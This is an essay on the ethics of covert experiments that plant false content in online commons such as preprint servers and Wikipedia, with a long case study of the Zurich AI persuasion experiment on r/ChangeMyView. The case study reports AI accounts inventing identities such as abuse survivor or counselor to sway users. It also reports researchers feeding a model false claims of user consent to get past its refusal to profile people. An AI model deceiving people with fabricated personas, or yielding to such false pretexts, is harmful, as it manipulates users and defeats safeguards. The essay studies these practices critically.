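Doctors rely on something like hypothetical consent when they treat an unconscious patient, but they cannot ask the patient, and the treatment is for the patient's own good. A researcher could ask forum members but chooses not to, and the benefits go mostly to other people. Anyone who thinks a study can be justified by predicting that people would agree to it should also accept that predicting they would refuse rules it out.

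Bok argued that anyone who wants to justify a lie should be able to defend it publicly to reasonable people. This test does not depend on guessing what each person would say. Researchers could meet it without ruining an experiment if they defended the general method openly and kept only the time and place secret. A successful defense would show that the method was reasonable, but not that any particular person had agreed to it.

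Researchers can come closer to real consent by recruiting people who agree in advance to some unspecified deception. Schrag allows that such volunteers may have given reasonable consent if nobody pressured them. But a researcher cannot easily limit an experiment on an open forum to volunteers, because anyone may read and reply to a planted comment.

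## The case that a commons can itself be wronged

Some critics of planted content think it mainly damages what a community shares, and that researchers overlook this damage because they count harm one person at a time. A consent form covers only the person who signs it. If researchers post a fake paper to a preprint server with the agreement of every subject in their study, the server still contains a fake paper, and its other readers have one more reason to doubt what they find there.

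This view combines two claims, one about harm and one about authority. The first is that planted content wears down things the whole community depends on, such as trust and volunteers' willingness to contribute. The second is that people who have built something together may decide what outsiders do to it, so researchers who ignore their decision wrong them even if no damage follows. A preprint server has no interests of its own, so strictly speaking the researchers would wrong the community, not the server.

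### What planted content uses up

The idea that knowledge can be a commons draws on research about fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons*, point out that any commons is prone to social dilemmas, such as the temptation to benefit without contributing. They list "pollution and degradation" among the typical threats to a knowledge commons. *A Framework for Analyzing the Knowledge Commons* (2005), a draft chapter for the same book, includes spam and a lack of quality control among its examples of pollution.

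The comparison with fisheries has an obvious weakness. Fish are what Hess and Ostrom call a "subtractive" resource, because one person's catch leaves less for everyone else. Knowledge is mostly not subtractive, and they note that useful knowledge does more good as more people share it. Pollock, in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, accepts the analogy but argues that knowledge commons differ fundamentally from traditional ones.

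People can use up the time and trust that keep an archive reliable, even if nobody can use up the knowledge in it. A moderator who spends an hour investigating a fake account can't spend that hour on anything else. Trust can also run down, since a reader who has been fooled twice by fake papers will probably be warier of the next genuine one. Hess and Ostrom count trust and reciprocity among the things a well-designed commons requires. The analogy with a fishery therefore works better for trust and volunteers' time than for the knowledge itself.

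### Epistemic pollution

Philosophers use the term *epistemic pollution* for things that make it harder for people to form accurate beliefs. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), Neil Levy argues that even well-informed people get most things right by relying on others, because they can't check the evidence themselves. To decide whom to rely on, they look for markers of expertise such as credentials and peer-reviewed publications. Levy thinks the imitation of these markers is a major source of pollution, because it makes them a poor guide to who is an expert.

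According to Levy, imitation misleads some people and also gives others a good reason to trust genuine sources less. He describes how drug companies worked with the publisher Elsevier to produce promotional material that looked like peer-reviewed journals. Elsevier's prestige made the material look reliable, and when people discovered the deception, both Elsevier and academic journals in general looked less legitimate.

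A fake preprint could have the same effect, since it looks credible partly because of the genuine papers around it. The researchers' good intentions may not prevent this. Levy thinks people can introduce pollutants without meaning to deceive anyone, for example by sincerely setting up an alternative institution that others mistake for an authoritative one.

There is some evidence that doubt can spread from disguised material to honest material. For *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built an AI writing assistant for people who reply to posts in online mental health communities, and interviewed 15 people who had tried it. Participants expected that if such tools became common, readers would start to doubt even replies written entirely by people, an effect the researchers call "authorship spillover." These were predictions about an openly available tool, so they don't measure the effect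 of a covert experiment. Still, forum members who learn that some accounts were AI-written personas are in a similar position, and they may also suspect people who had nothing to do with the study.

Another philosopher, Shane Ryan, thinks people have a duty to prevent such damage. The Irish Times' *How do we create the right 'environment' for public debate?* reports his view that we should protect the "epistemic environment" much as we should care for the planet, through individual and collective action. In *Epistemic environmentalism*, Ryan (2018) proposed that experts and certain institutions could be listed on a register of epistemic polluters if they give dishonest testimony, because they play a special role in what other people come to know.

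It is unclear whether an academic who plants a false paper and later reveals it would belong on such a register. Revealing it counts in the academic's favor, but the public relies on academics to distinguish real findings from invented ones, so Ryan's reason for holding experts to a higher standard applies especially strongly to them.

Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield argue that Levy's broader theory requires uncritical deference to apparent experts, which Levy denies in *Being rational about radical environmentalism*. The case against planted content requires only that people often cannot check what they read and that fakes make it riskier for them to rely on others, so it does not depend on who is right about the broader theory.

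Defenders of these experiments can also draw on Levy's account, because he considers distrust rational when the markers of expertise really are unreliable. If a preprint server accepts papers about an invented disease, then readers who assumed that someone had checked its papers were trusting it too much, and the experiment corrects their mistake. This is a fair point about some of the lost trust, but readers who learn of a fake paper still don't know which other papers to doubt, so they may discount sound ones too, as the Elsevier case suggests.

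### One small cost, fifty times over

An example with invented numbers shows how a serious harm can go unnoticed. Suppose a preprint server has 60,000 regular readers. A research team posts several fake papers, studies how 200 of the readers respond, and publishes the results. All 60,000 readers hear about the study, and each spends an extra six minutes over the next year checking that papers are genuine.

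The team's ethics board considers the 200 subjects. Losing six minutes is trivial for any of them, so the board reasonably concludes that the risk is minimal. Suppose that teams at fifty universities run similar studies in the same year. Each team reasons, correctly, that its own study takes only six minutes of a reader's time.

| Invented example | One study | Fifty studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to each reader | 6 minutes | 5 hours |
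| Cost to subjects, as each board sees it | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost to all 60,000 readers | 6,000 hours | 300,000 hours |

If the teams only question chatbots about the papers, each board may see no human subjects and therefore a cost of zero.

A defender may reasonably object to the total of 6,000 hours for a single study, because it adds up trivial losses of time across thousands of people and nobody experiences the sum. The objection does not apply to the five hours that each reader loses when there are fifty studies, because one person loses all five.

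The example also assumes that each new study adds as much harm as the last, which may not be true. After ten studies, readers might already be checking as carefully as they ever will, in which case later studies would add nothing to their work. The harm could also jump suddenly. Suppose each study gives the volunteers who screen submissions six extra minutes of work, and they will quit if the total exceeds four hours a year. They would all quit at the forty-first study in a year, though no study would have driven them away on its own.

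Levy describes epistemic pollution as a collective action problem, in which most people would be better off with less of it but no one can make a significant difference alone. The classic example is the biologist Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons," in which herdsmen keep adding cattle to a shared pasture until they ruin it. Hess and Ostrom reply that many real communities avoid this outcome, partly because their members communicate and agree on rules. Visiting researchers are more like Hardin's herdsmen, because they may not know about one another's studies and can leave when they have their data.

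This argument supports limiting the number of experiments, but not necessarily banning them, since a server might easily absorb one or two a year. Somebody has to keep count, and fifty separate ethics boards cannot do so if each sees only its own university's applications. The people who run the server could keep count if researchers told them about each experiment, which is a practical reason to ask them, whether or not they have any special moral authority.

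Turkopticon is a site where workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor marketplace, rate the "requesters" who post tasks. An experiment there suggests that boards do miss such harms. According to Turkopticon's *For those studying Turkers (Journalists, researchers, etc.)*, an academic planted invented requesters with varying ratings to measure how ratings affected workers. Some workers noticed them but could not tell whether they were a scam, vandalism or research, and spent at least 50 hours over two days trying to find out.

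Turkopticon complains that neither the researcher nor the IRB understood that fake reviews would damage the "fragile trust" that gives its ratings meaning. It adds that the workers' anxious investigation was itself a harm, as unpaid wages would have been. Turkopticon gives only its own side and doesn't identify the experiment, so the researcher may have had an answer. Still, workers who were suspicious enough to investigate spent the 50 hours doing so, and a board that asked only whether the deception would cost anyone money would not have counted that time.

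### How communities claim authority over research

Some communities, including the maintainers of the Linux kernel, have written their own rules for researchers. Wikipedia's are among the most explicit. Its guideline *Do not create hoaxes* asks people not to plant disinformation to test whether the community will catch it. It argues that such a test would teach nobody anything, because others have already "tried, tested, and confirmed" that hoaxes can get in. Editors mark most hoaxes for deletion within hours, but a few sophisticated ones have survived for years. Readers who rely on a hoax may lose marks on schoolwork or, if the subject is medical, come to serious harm. The guideline recommends that anyone curious about Wikipedia's accuracy look for existing errors, check how long they have been there and correct them.

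Past hoaxes tested Wikipedia's editors and do not show whether an AI system will repeat a false claim, so a researcher studying chatbots can answer the complaint that a new test is pointless. That answer does not address the possible harm to readers, which is the same whatever the researcher wants to learn.

A separate policy, on Wikipedia's page about what Wikipedia is not, is based less on harm and more on the community's right to decide. Under the heading "Wikipedia is not a laboratory," it prohibits research that disrupts the community or damages articles "even temporarily," and researchers who break the rule can lose their editing privileges. Researchers must raise potentially controversial projects at the Village pump, a public discussion page, before starting them. These include any that directly change articles, because editors expect contributors to try to improve the encyclopedia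 without a competing motive such as research. Under the policy, researchers should also respect the wishes of editors who opt out of being studied.

This policy bans even temporary damage to articles, so planting false statements would violate it even if researchers had defended the general method in public beforehand.

Wikipedia's editors also treat their own attention as something researchers can use up. Wikipedia's research recruitment page, an advisory essay and not a policy, asks researchers to get the community's agreement before messaging large numbers of editors, because researchers want more participants than the community can supply. This addresses the fifty-teams problem directly, although the page is about recruitment for open studies.

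The value of covert tests was once less settled. *Academic Researchers in Wikimedia Communities* (2010), a proposal for a panel discussion, listed among its unresolved issues whether "breaching experiments" were worthwhile. These experiments deliberately break a community's norms to see how people respond, for instance by vandalizing an article and timing the repair.

Wikipedia's rules resemble *group consent*, the idea that some research needs a community's agreement as well as each participant's. Researchers who work with Indigenous peoples, for example, often seek a community's approval before recruiting its members. One reason is that a study can affect people who never joined it. *Should I Get Involved?* (Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra, 2022) gives the example of researchers who name a software project, report its security flaws and blame them on poor training. Readers may then assume that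 everyone who worked on the project is incompetent, even if only a few people caused the flaws.

Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra also quote two questions that the scholar David Berry raised in 2004, and leave both open. Must every member of a community agree before anyone studies it, or can a few people represent the group? Must the community also agree before the results are published?

Group consent is usually an added safeguard, not a substitute for individual consent. A community's leaders can refuse a study, but their approval does not oblige any member to take part. On this model, moderators could refuse an experiment on a forum's behalf but could not consent for its individual members. The moderators' role in the Reddit case depends on this distinction.

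Research on traditional commons offers some support for respecting a community's rules. Hess and Ostrom report that in most long-lasting commons institutions, outside authorities respect the members' right to make their own rules. They caution that this finding comes from small, homogeneous systems and may not apply to something as large as a knowledge commons. The finding also concerns what helps institutions survive, so it supports an obligation for researchers to obey a forum's rules only if one also believes that the forum is worth preserving or that its members have a right to govern it.

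### Who may speak for a commons

Who belongs to a knowledge commons is often unclear. Hess and Ostrom distinguish its users from those who provide its content and infrastructure and those who set its policies. Wikipedia readers who might believe a hoax have little part in the discussions where editors make the rules. Not all editors accept the people who enforce those rules, either. P2P Foundation's *Wikipedia and Research Ethics* reports frequent complaints on sites critical of Wikipedia that some administrators abuse their position and answer to nobody.

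A defender of community authority can reply that moderators don't need to represent everyone to refuse a study. They would have to deal with the planted content, so they can at least object to the use of their own time. But they cannot consent on behalf of readers who were never consulted, so their refusal is stronger evidence against running a study than their approval is for running it.

Open discussion may also produce a more legitimate decision than a private message to whoever is in charge. The philosopher Kitsik defends "participatory environmentalism," in which people improve their shared epistemic environment through rational deliberation and so keep control over the beliefs it shapes. A public proposal at the Village pump comes closer to this ideal, although people with the most free time may still dominate the discussion.

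A more serious worry is that moderators could block research that would expose their own failings. Critics have raised a similar concern about guidelines for studying Wikipedia's neutrality. In *Wikipedia is built on a "neutral point of view"* (2025), researchers from the University of Technology Sydney objected to a requirement to "communicate in ways that strengthen Wikipedia" and to pair criticism with suggestions for improvement. They considered this a narrow view of what research is for. The Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025) also criticized the guidelines for prescribing researchers' responsibilities to the community. A community that could enforce such terms might permit only the research it wanted.

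However, letting a community veto experiments need not prevent people from criticizing it. Wikipedia's laboratory policy treats the analysis of articles and discussion pages as generally uncontroversial, so a critic can document bias or count uncorrected errors without planting new ones. A veto is a more serious obstacle to criticism when the evidence is hidden, as when moderators are suspected of removing complaints about themselves. Testing those moderators without their permission would resemble the discrimination studies that researchers conduct without employers' consent.

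Those studies are justified partly because employers have power over the people they may be mistreating. By the same reasoning, moderators have a weaker claim to veto a study of how they use their power over members than one that merely uses their forum as a convenient place to test a language model.

### Whether bots have left any trust to damage

A study that uses false personas, as the Reddit awards experiment did, relies on some remaining trust in the forum. This weighs against another argument defenders may make, that a forum already full of bots has no trust left for researchers to damage.

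The reply is weaker when researchers plant a document to see whether a chatbot repeats it, because that test can succeed even if no human reader believes the document. Any damage would then come from the chatbot misleading people who trust it, or from lost confidence in the archive once the study becomes public.

How much one more fake matters also depends on whether the community can recover. If members have given up on a forum, another disguised account may make no difference. If they are still trying to remove the bots, it may matter more than in a healthy forum, just as catching more fish does more damage when the stock is already low. Levy warns that lost trust is hard to restore and that people are skeptical of repairs made by institutions they distrust. Academics could help by independently verifying that a forum's cleanup has worked, but members would have little reason to believe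 them if other academics had been running some of the bots.

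## The case for allowing such experiments under strict conditions

Some people who object to covert experiments would still allow a few under strict conditions, much as doctors may infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues develop this view by asking how each of the standards for infection trials would apply online. They start from the premise that anyone who deliberately creates harmful conditions to learn something must justify the risk, limit the harm, obtain consent or a justified waiver, and accept independent oversight. They offer their list as the start of a discussion and don't assume that every medical rule will carry over.

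### What each condition means for information

An infection trial must have a sound *scientific rationale*, meaning a clear hypothesis and a significant gap in knowledge to fill. Sen and colleagues ask the same of social studies and want the results to help people reduce harm online. Humphreys (2015) adds in *Reflections on the ethics of social experimentation* that the value of findings cannot justify risks if the findings aren't credible, for instance because the researchers chose what to report after seeing the data.

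A realistic setting does not guarantee a useful result. In *Perspectives from a Different Beach*, Desposato (2025) recalls a field experiment in which adding a third brake light to San Francisco taxis reduced rear-end collisions by 60 percent. After the light became compulsory, the long-term reduction was only 4.3 percent, presumably because drivers had got used to it. Findings about a chatbot may go out of date even faster, since companies keep replacing their models.

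Doctors must also show that *no alternative method*, such as an animal study, would answer the question. Sen and colleagues admit that few social studies could pass this test, because researchers can nearly always use a simulation, an archive or a survey instead. They therefore ask whether the alternatives would produce knowledge of equal validity, scale and realism, and they expect researchers to document why they rejected each one. This test is much easier to pass, because a covert experiment is usually the most realistic option. Almost any covert experiment would pass unless someone also asked how much realism the study needed.

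*Public engagement* means explaining a study to the people it may affect and changing the design in response to their concerns. Online, those people are often hard to identify. In *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media*, Straub and Burton (2025) propose that researchers, platforms and users govern social media experiments together. They observe that earlier calls for revised guidelines have produced none that "have stuck."

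On *independent review*, Sen and colleagues worry that many ethics boards lack digital expertise. Desposato worries more about how researchers use a board's approval. A leading experimentalist once defended a problematic study to him by saying, "Well, it got through the IRB."

Sen and colleagues provide a decision tree for *consent*. Researchers should ask each person for consent if they can. Otherwise, they should consider approval from the community, a public notice with a way to opt out, or a waiver from an ethics board. If a study involves deception, they should also ask the platform or its moderators. The *right to withdraw* is harder to adapt, because people cannot leave a study they don't know about. Even someone who learns of it later can only withdraw their data, because they have already read the false claim.

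*Risk minimisation* in an infection trial includes giving the lowest dose that works. Sen and colleagues suggest measuring a dose of misinformation by how often, how intensely and for how long people encounter it. In their view, one mild falsehood might not be a serious problem, but repeated, emotionally charged lies would be unethical. They do not say where the limit lies between those extremes.

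Some evidence suggests that even small exposures matter. In a 2023 experiment, Clifford and Sullivan asked members of a survey panel 18 questions about conspiracy theories and followed the respondents for several weeks. Conspiracy beliefs rose by about 3 percent. The effect appeared mainly when questions only asked people to agree or disagree with a conspiracy theory, and it mostly disappeared when the questions also offered another explanation. This suggests that a small change in wording can sometimes make a harmful study nearly harmless. Bit by Bit's *Replace, Refine, and Reduce* recommends looking for such changes, along with less invasive methods and smaller samples.

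The last condition concerns *third-party risk*. Doctors can isolate an infected volunteer, but someone who has read a false claim may repeat it to friends. Sen and colleagues suggest limiting how much researchers post, working in restricted parts of a platform, and debriefing third parties as well as subjects. But researchers who cannot identify their readers are unlikely to find the third parties they would need to debrief.

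### The debate over experiments on voters

Political scientists have argued about similar conditions for their own field experiments. According to *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research*, political scientists have run experiments without consent since at least the mid-1920s, when a researcher sent information about voting to randomly chosen districts in Chicago.

Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi argued in *Ethics in field experimentation* (2020) that some field experiments endanger people, including people outside the group the researchers set out to influence. Brown University's *Field research has changed, and so should ethical guidelines, Brown professor says* (2020) describes turnout studies that altered election outcomes with racially charged mailers and visits from fake candidates, and financial aid studies that gave or withheld money in ways that left some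 people homeless. The article does not name the studies, so it is hard to judge how strong the evidence for these effects is. McDermott still considers large field experiments valuable. She and Hatemi want journals, professional associations and research institutions to set and enforce new standards.

The American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* in April 2020. Under these principles, covert research counts as deception, and researchers should generally seek consent, especially if they have reason to think people would refuse. The guidance also covers risks to society. In its example, researchers buy Facebook advertisements that reproduce real campaign advertising, and the social risk is minimal if the advertisements are too few to change an election and put no "false or misleading information into political processes."

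Planted falsehoods would not qualify under this test, no matter how few people saw them. APSA's guidance covers only political processes, but a preprint server could reasonably adopt an equivalent rule. Its readers depend on accurate papers at least as much as voters depend on accurate advertisements.

However, researchers may depart from APSA's principles if they explain why when they publish. APSA says the principles are not rules or a checklist, and are not meant for issuing sanctions. McDermott and Hatemi want firmer standards.

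Researchers also disagree, more fundamentally, about whether medical ethics is the right model. Humphreys thinks it often isn't, and imagines community groups asking a researcher to test whether street lights reduce violent crime in a slum. The subjects are the criminals, who would refuse consent and gain nothing from the research. The groups installing the lights are in the most danger, because criminals might retaliate against them, so rules that protect subjects would protect the wrong people. Humphreys traces the mismatch to medicine's concern with keeping patients' trust, and argues that social scientists must also keep the trust of their research partners and the public. *Toward a Separate Ethics of Political Field Experiments* similarly argues that principles from clinical research leave political scientists without the language to discuss political effects.

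In *The Ethics of Public Policy Experiments*, MacKay replies that social scientists have borrowed too little from medicine, because many rely on the Belmont Report and overlook forty years of later work. He adapts that work by counting risks to bystanders when weighing a study's harms and benefits. He also argues that private researchers must take more care than governments to obtain consent, because a legitimate government has a right to make policy for its residents and a researcher does not. Most people who plant content in a commons likewise have no authority over its readers.

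### A false paper with a label and a removal date

To see how the conditions work in practice, suppose researchers want to know whether chatbots notice a statement in a paper that the paper is fake. They write one claiming that spider plants remove mould spores from bedroom air, and post it to a preprint server under invented names without telling anyone at the server beforehand. The title and abstract look normal, but in one sentence of the methods section the researchers disclose that the data are fabricated and give a contact address. Every week they ask six chatbots about mould. After 60 days they ask the server to withdraw the paper.

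| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific rationale | Passes | The question is clear, and developers could use the answer |
| No alternative method | Not shown | The team has not tried the paper on a private copy of the archive |
| Public engagement | Fails | The team consulted nobody |
| Independent review | Doubtful | A board may find no human subjects and never assess the plan |
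| Consent | Fails | Neither the server's staff nor its readers agreed |
| Risk minimisation | Partly passes | There is only one paper, but someone with asthma might buy plants instead of dealing with damp |
| Third-party risk | Fails | Chatbots may repeat the claim to people who never see the label |
| Right to withdraw | Fails | Readers don't know they are part of anything |

The label and the removal date protect readers less than they seem to. The label helps only people who read as far as the methods section, and many readers stop at the abstract. The removal date applies only to the copy on the server. It is also fixed regardless of when the team gets its answer, so if a chatbot repeats the claim in the first week, the paper still stays up for about seven more weeks.

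The team could fix much of this. It could replace the claim about mould with one about the wing markings of an invented moth, which hardly anyone would act on. It could withdraw the paper as soon as one chatbot repeats the claim without a warning, or after the 60 days if none does. It could also ask the server's staff for permission, and the staff could announce that the site will host a few marked test papers that year, without saying which ones.

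The label could change too. The researchers want to test chatbots and have no need to deceive people, so they could put a large warning on the first page as an image. Human readers would see it immediately, while software that extracts only the text might miss it. (So would blind readers who use screen-reading software, and the server would need another way to warn them.)

These changes have drawbacks. A chatbot may repeat a claim about an obscure moth more readily than one about mould, because it will find nothing that contradicts the moth claim, so the result would be weaker evidence of how chatbots handle health advice. Stopping at the first repetition means the team won't learn how many of the six chatbots would eventually have repeated the claim. Developers who read the server's announcement might also prepare for the test.

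Even the redesigned study lacks the consent of individual readers. Humphreys lists several substitutes. Under *superset consent*, people agree to a range of possible experiments without knowing which will take place. Under *proxy consent*, they choose a delegate who hears the full details and decides for them. A server could offer either to its registered users, but not to someone who arrives from a search engine, let alone someone who only sees a chatbot's answer.

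Asking people for consent afterwards, which Humphreys calls *deferred consent*, would not help much, because it only lets them control how researchers use the data they contributed. Readers of the moth paper contribute no data, so they would have nothing left to refuse.

The team can also appeal to APSA's principles, which sometimes permit covert or deceptive research on powerful institutions, including corporations, even when it may cause more than minimal harm. A company that sells a chatbot to millions of people plausibly qualifies, so the team may not need its permission. But the paper would reach the company through the server's staff and readers, who are not powerful in this sense, so the exception does not cover them.

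### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Unlike volunteers in infection trials, readers of a public information system have not agreed to take part, and nobody can isolate them. The lack of consent matters more than the lack of isolation. WHO's *Human challenge trials for vaccine development* treats "truly informed consent" as essential. Deliberately infecting a healthy person without it would be assault, however carefully the doctor chose the dose. The other conditions make a trial safer and more useful, but researchers who meet all of them without consent still have not shown that they were entitled to run the study on those people.

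Defenders of the middle view can answer that a false claim about a moth is far less dangerous than a virus, so it requires less consent. Consent waivers rest on this reasoning, and it seems right for harms that researchers can predict and keep small. But Sen and colleagues acknowledge that exposure online is more diffuse and less predictable than infection, and that too few studies have followed people long enough to reveal lasting effects. For medical research, *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* calls for especially high standards when uncertainty is high or public trust in research is particularly crucial.

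Environmental releases may be a closer comparison. Some scientists hope to release mosquitoes carrying a gene drive, a genetic change that spreads through a wild population. Residents could not opt out individually, and the release would be hard to reverse. Research like this has to rely largely on the affected community's agreement, where a clinic would rely on individual consent. By that standard, the moth paper would need, as its central requirement rather than a fallback, permission from the server's staff and an open discussion among its users.

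### Whether the conditions permit anything

Read strictly, the conditions would rule out most of the covert experiments that researchers have run. Sen and colleagues expect researchers to follow a platform's terms of service, and note that Facebook forbids the kind of automation that X partly allows. They also want a community's approval when individual consent is impossible. The Reddit awards experiment would probably fail these conditions, since its researchers worked around the site's restrictions on automated awards. The tests of hiring discrimination that ethics boards have long accepted might also fail, because employers are unlikely to authorize a study of their own prejudice. APSA's exception for powerful institutions handles such cases better.

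Some studies would pass. Sen and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to *honeypots*, decoy computers or accounts that security researchers set up to observe attackers. Researchers cannot ask attackers for consent without ruining the study, but they can isolate the decoy, and the people who encounter it are mostly those trying to break in. The redesigned moth paper might also pass if the server's users supported it and the team could show that it could not answer the question using a private copy of the archive.

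The same conditions would permit almost anything if read loosely. Researchers should obtain consent "wherever possible," debrief people or justify not doing so, and allow withdrawal or explain why they can't. A team that judges its own justifications can meet all of these conditions just by writing them. This is a good reason to prefer McDermott and Hatemi's demand for enforcement to APSA's reliance on researchers' judgment, at least when the people at risk have no chance to refuse.

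## Was consent needed, and whose? The Reddit persuasion experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich researchers ran an experiment on members of r/ChangeMyView without asking for their consent or giving them a chance to refuse. They told the forum's moderators only after they had finished posting. The researchers had serious reasons for this, because covert AI persuasion is an important subject, people may react differently if they know about it, and members of this forum invite strangers to change their minds.

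### How the experiment worked

The forum has almost four million users. Anyone who replies directly to a member's post must challenge at least part of the view it expresses. If a reply convinces the original poster to reconsider, they award it a "delta," and the researchers counted each delta as a successful persuasion.

The researchers described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they circulated without their names. It had six steps:

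1. A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which some of the models would not have had.
2. The researchers' software randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalization condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies.
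5. Another model judged the candidates against each other in a knockout tournament.
6. An account that looked like an ordinary user's posted the winner, after a random delay of between ten minutes and three hours.

A member of the team also read every comment to check that it was not harmful or unethical. The researchers reported these results:

| Condition | What the model used | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
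|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalization | The post and the guesses about its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community aligned | The post, with a model further trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human baseline | Not applicable | 3% | 2–3% |

On average, the personalized comments earned deltas at a higher rate than 99 percent of the individual users in the comparison. The researchers also reported that no user raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and took this as a hint that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities. But according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), the researchers tried to launch 34 accounts, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks.

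### What the success rate measured

These results are less impressive than they look. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only 478, because they dropped every post that was deleted after the AI replied. If people who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their posts, dropping those posts made the AI look more persuasive than it was. The researchers did not report whether deletions differed between the conditions, or whether they also excluded deleted posts from the human baseline.

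The comparison with people also favored the AI. Each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts, as judged by a model, while the human baseline included direct replies of any quality. The comparison with individual users partly answers this objection because it included experienced debaters who had earned at least 30 deltas, and the personalized comments beat 98 percent of them too. But The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out that the analysis assumes nobody else in the forum was using AI to improve their arguments.

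A delta is also weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. People can award one for a single good point, and the researchers did not report asking anyone about their views later.

The generic and personalized comments did about equally well, so the experiment gave no good evidence that profiling people made the AI more persuasive. This is the most relevant result for the ethics of the study, because profiling was its most intrusive part and the researchers learned very little from it. They could not have known this in advance, and a sample this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

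Published reports differ on the number of comments. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. An archive that the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments, and an analysis of it gives the number of accounts as 33 in one place and 34 in another. The researchers' abstract mentions only 1,061 posts, perhaps because they wrote it while the experiment was still running. Nobody seems to have explained why the archive has 251 fewer comments than The Decoder reported, though some may have disappeared before the moderators compiled it.

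If the AI accounts earned 137 deltas for the larger total of 1,783 comments, their overall success rate was about 8 percent. That is less than half the rate the researchers reported for their two best conditions, but still well above the human baseline.

### Invented lives and inferred ones

The AI accounts often supported their arguments with invented experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* describes one account that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that criticized the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man," and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Another posed as a trauma counselor.

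In their defense, the researchers said that a person had checked each comment and that none advocated harmful positions. But The Decoder reports that one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The reviewer either missed the problem or did not consider the comment harmful, so the checks were a weak safeguard.

In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify every comment in the archive. They distinguished *identity adoption*, in which the AI claimed an identity such as lawyer, immigrant or veteran, from *identity targeting*, in which it referred to characteristics of the person it was answering, such as age or religion. They found adoption in 43 percent of comments, targeting in 46 percent, and at least one of the two in 67 percent. They checked 100 classifications by hand and found no systematic errors.

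The adoption figure is the more damaging one. A language model has no profession, nationality or past, so nearly all of these claims, which appeared in 657 comments, must have been false. They were a routine part of the experiment rather than a few lapses that the reviewers had missed.

The 46 percent targeting figure needs more caution because it is not an estimate of how often the AI used what it had inferred about a particular user. Jaidka and Ahmed's examples include one comment that mentions teenagers in general and another that refers to American tourists. Such remarks are normal in a political argument and do not require a profile of anyone.

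The archive does not record which condition each comment came from, so it cannot show whether the false identities were mostly a product of personalization. The original experiment could not show how much those identities contributed to persuasion either, because the researchers randomized the information the model received but not whether it could invent a life story. To measure the effect of the hundreds of lies they told about personal experience, they needed a comparison group of comments without invented testimony.

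The researchers also gave false information to one of their own models. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions for profiling users, which told the model that these users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data," and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The researchers probably did this to stop the model from refusing the task, although they do not seem to have explained their reasons.

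A defender can correctly point out that this sentence deceived software, not a person, and did not add to the harm users suffered. But it is awkward for the researchers because it suggests that they expected consent to matter to anyone, or any system, deciding whether to help them. They told critics that the profiles used only broad demographic categories and that a two-step process protected privacy. The Decoder found that this account did not fully match their preregistered plan, which included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive.

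### Who was responsible

The researchers submitted the plan to an ethics committee at the University of Zurich in April 2024. According to Swissinfo, the experiment was one of four studies in the application and the only one with AI bots. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants "as much as possible," and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

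The experiment conflicted with the recommendation about rules because r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers could have complied only by labeling their accounts or persuading the moderators to make an exception, and they did neither. They still wrote in their abstract that the committee had approved the study, and they told forum users that the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. The university's account of the committee's advice does not include this acknowledgment.

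According to *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the moderators' announcement of the experiment to members, the committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, but the researchers then switched to personalized arguments and specially trained models without consulting it again. The committee's advice therefore did not cover some of the features that people later found most objectionable.

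Responsibility became even less clear when the lead researcher left the university in September 2024, two months before the experiment started. The university told Swissinfo that none of its researchers or students were working on the project while it was running, so responsibility lay with the researchers. Yet it gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The university has not named anyone, so it is unclear whether the principal investigator is the lead researcher who had left.

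The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also wanted to debrief the forum. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by the hostile reaction and refused requests to apologize to the community and to promise not to publish. The moderators filed a complaint with the university, waited for its answer, and on April 26 told members what had happened.

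The university replied that the risks were minimal and the insights important, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators argued that publication would reward the researchers and encourage others to do the same. Two days after the announcement, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company was preparing formal legal demands. Reddit banned the accounts. Within days the researchers agreed not to publish, and later offered a "full and deeply felt apology." One of them told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

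The study that used the forum's members as subjects will probably never go through peer review. The moderators had a reasonable argument for this outcome, since researchers who expect to publish without permission have little reason to ask for it. But it also means nobody can properly check the claim that AI is several times as persuasive as people, which news outlets had already reported around the world.

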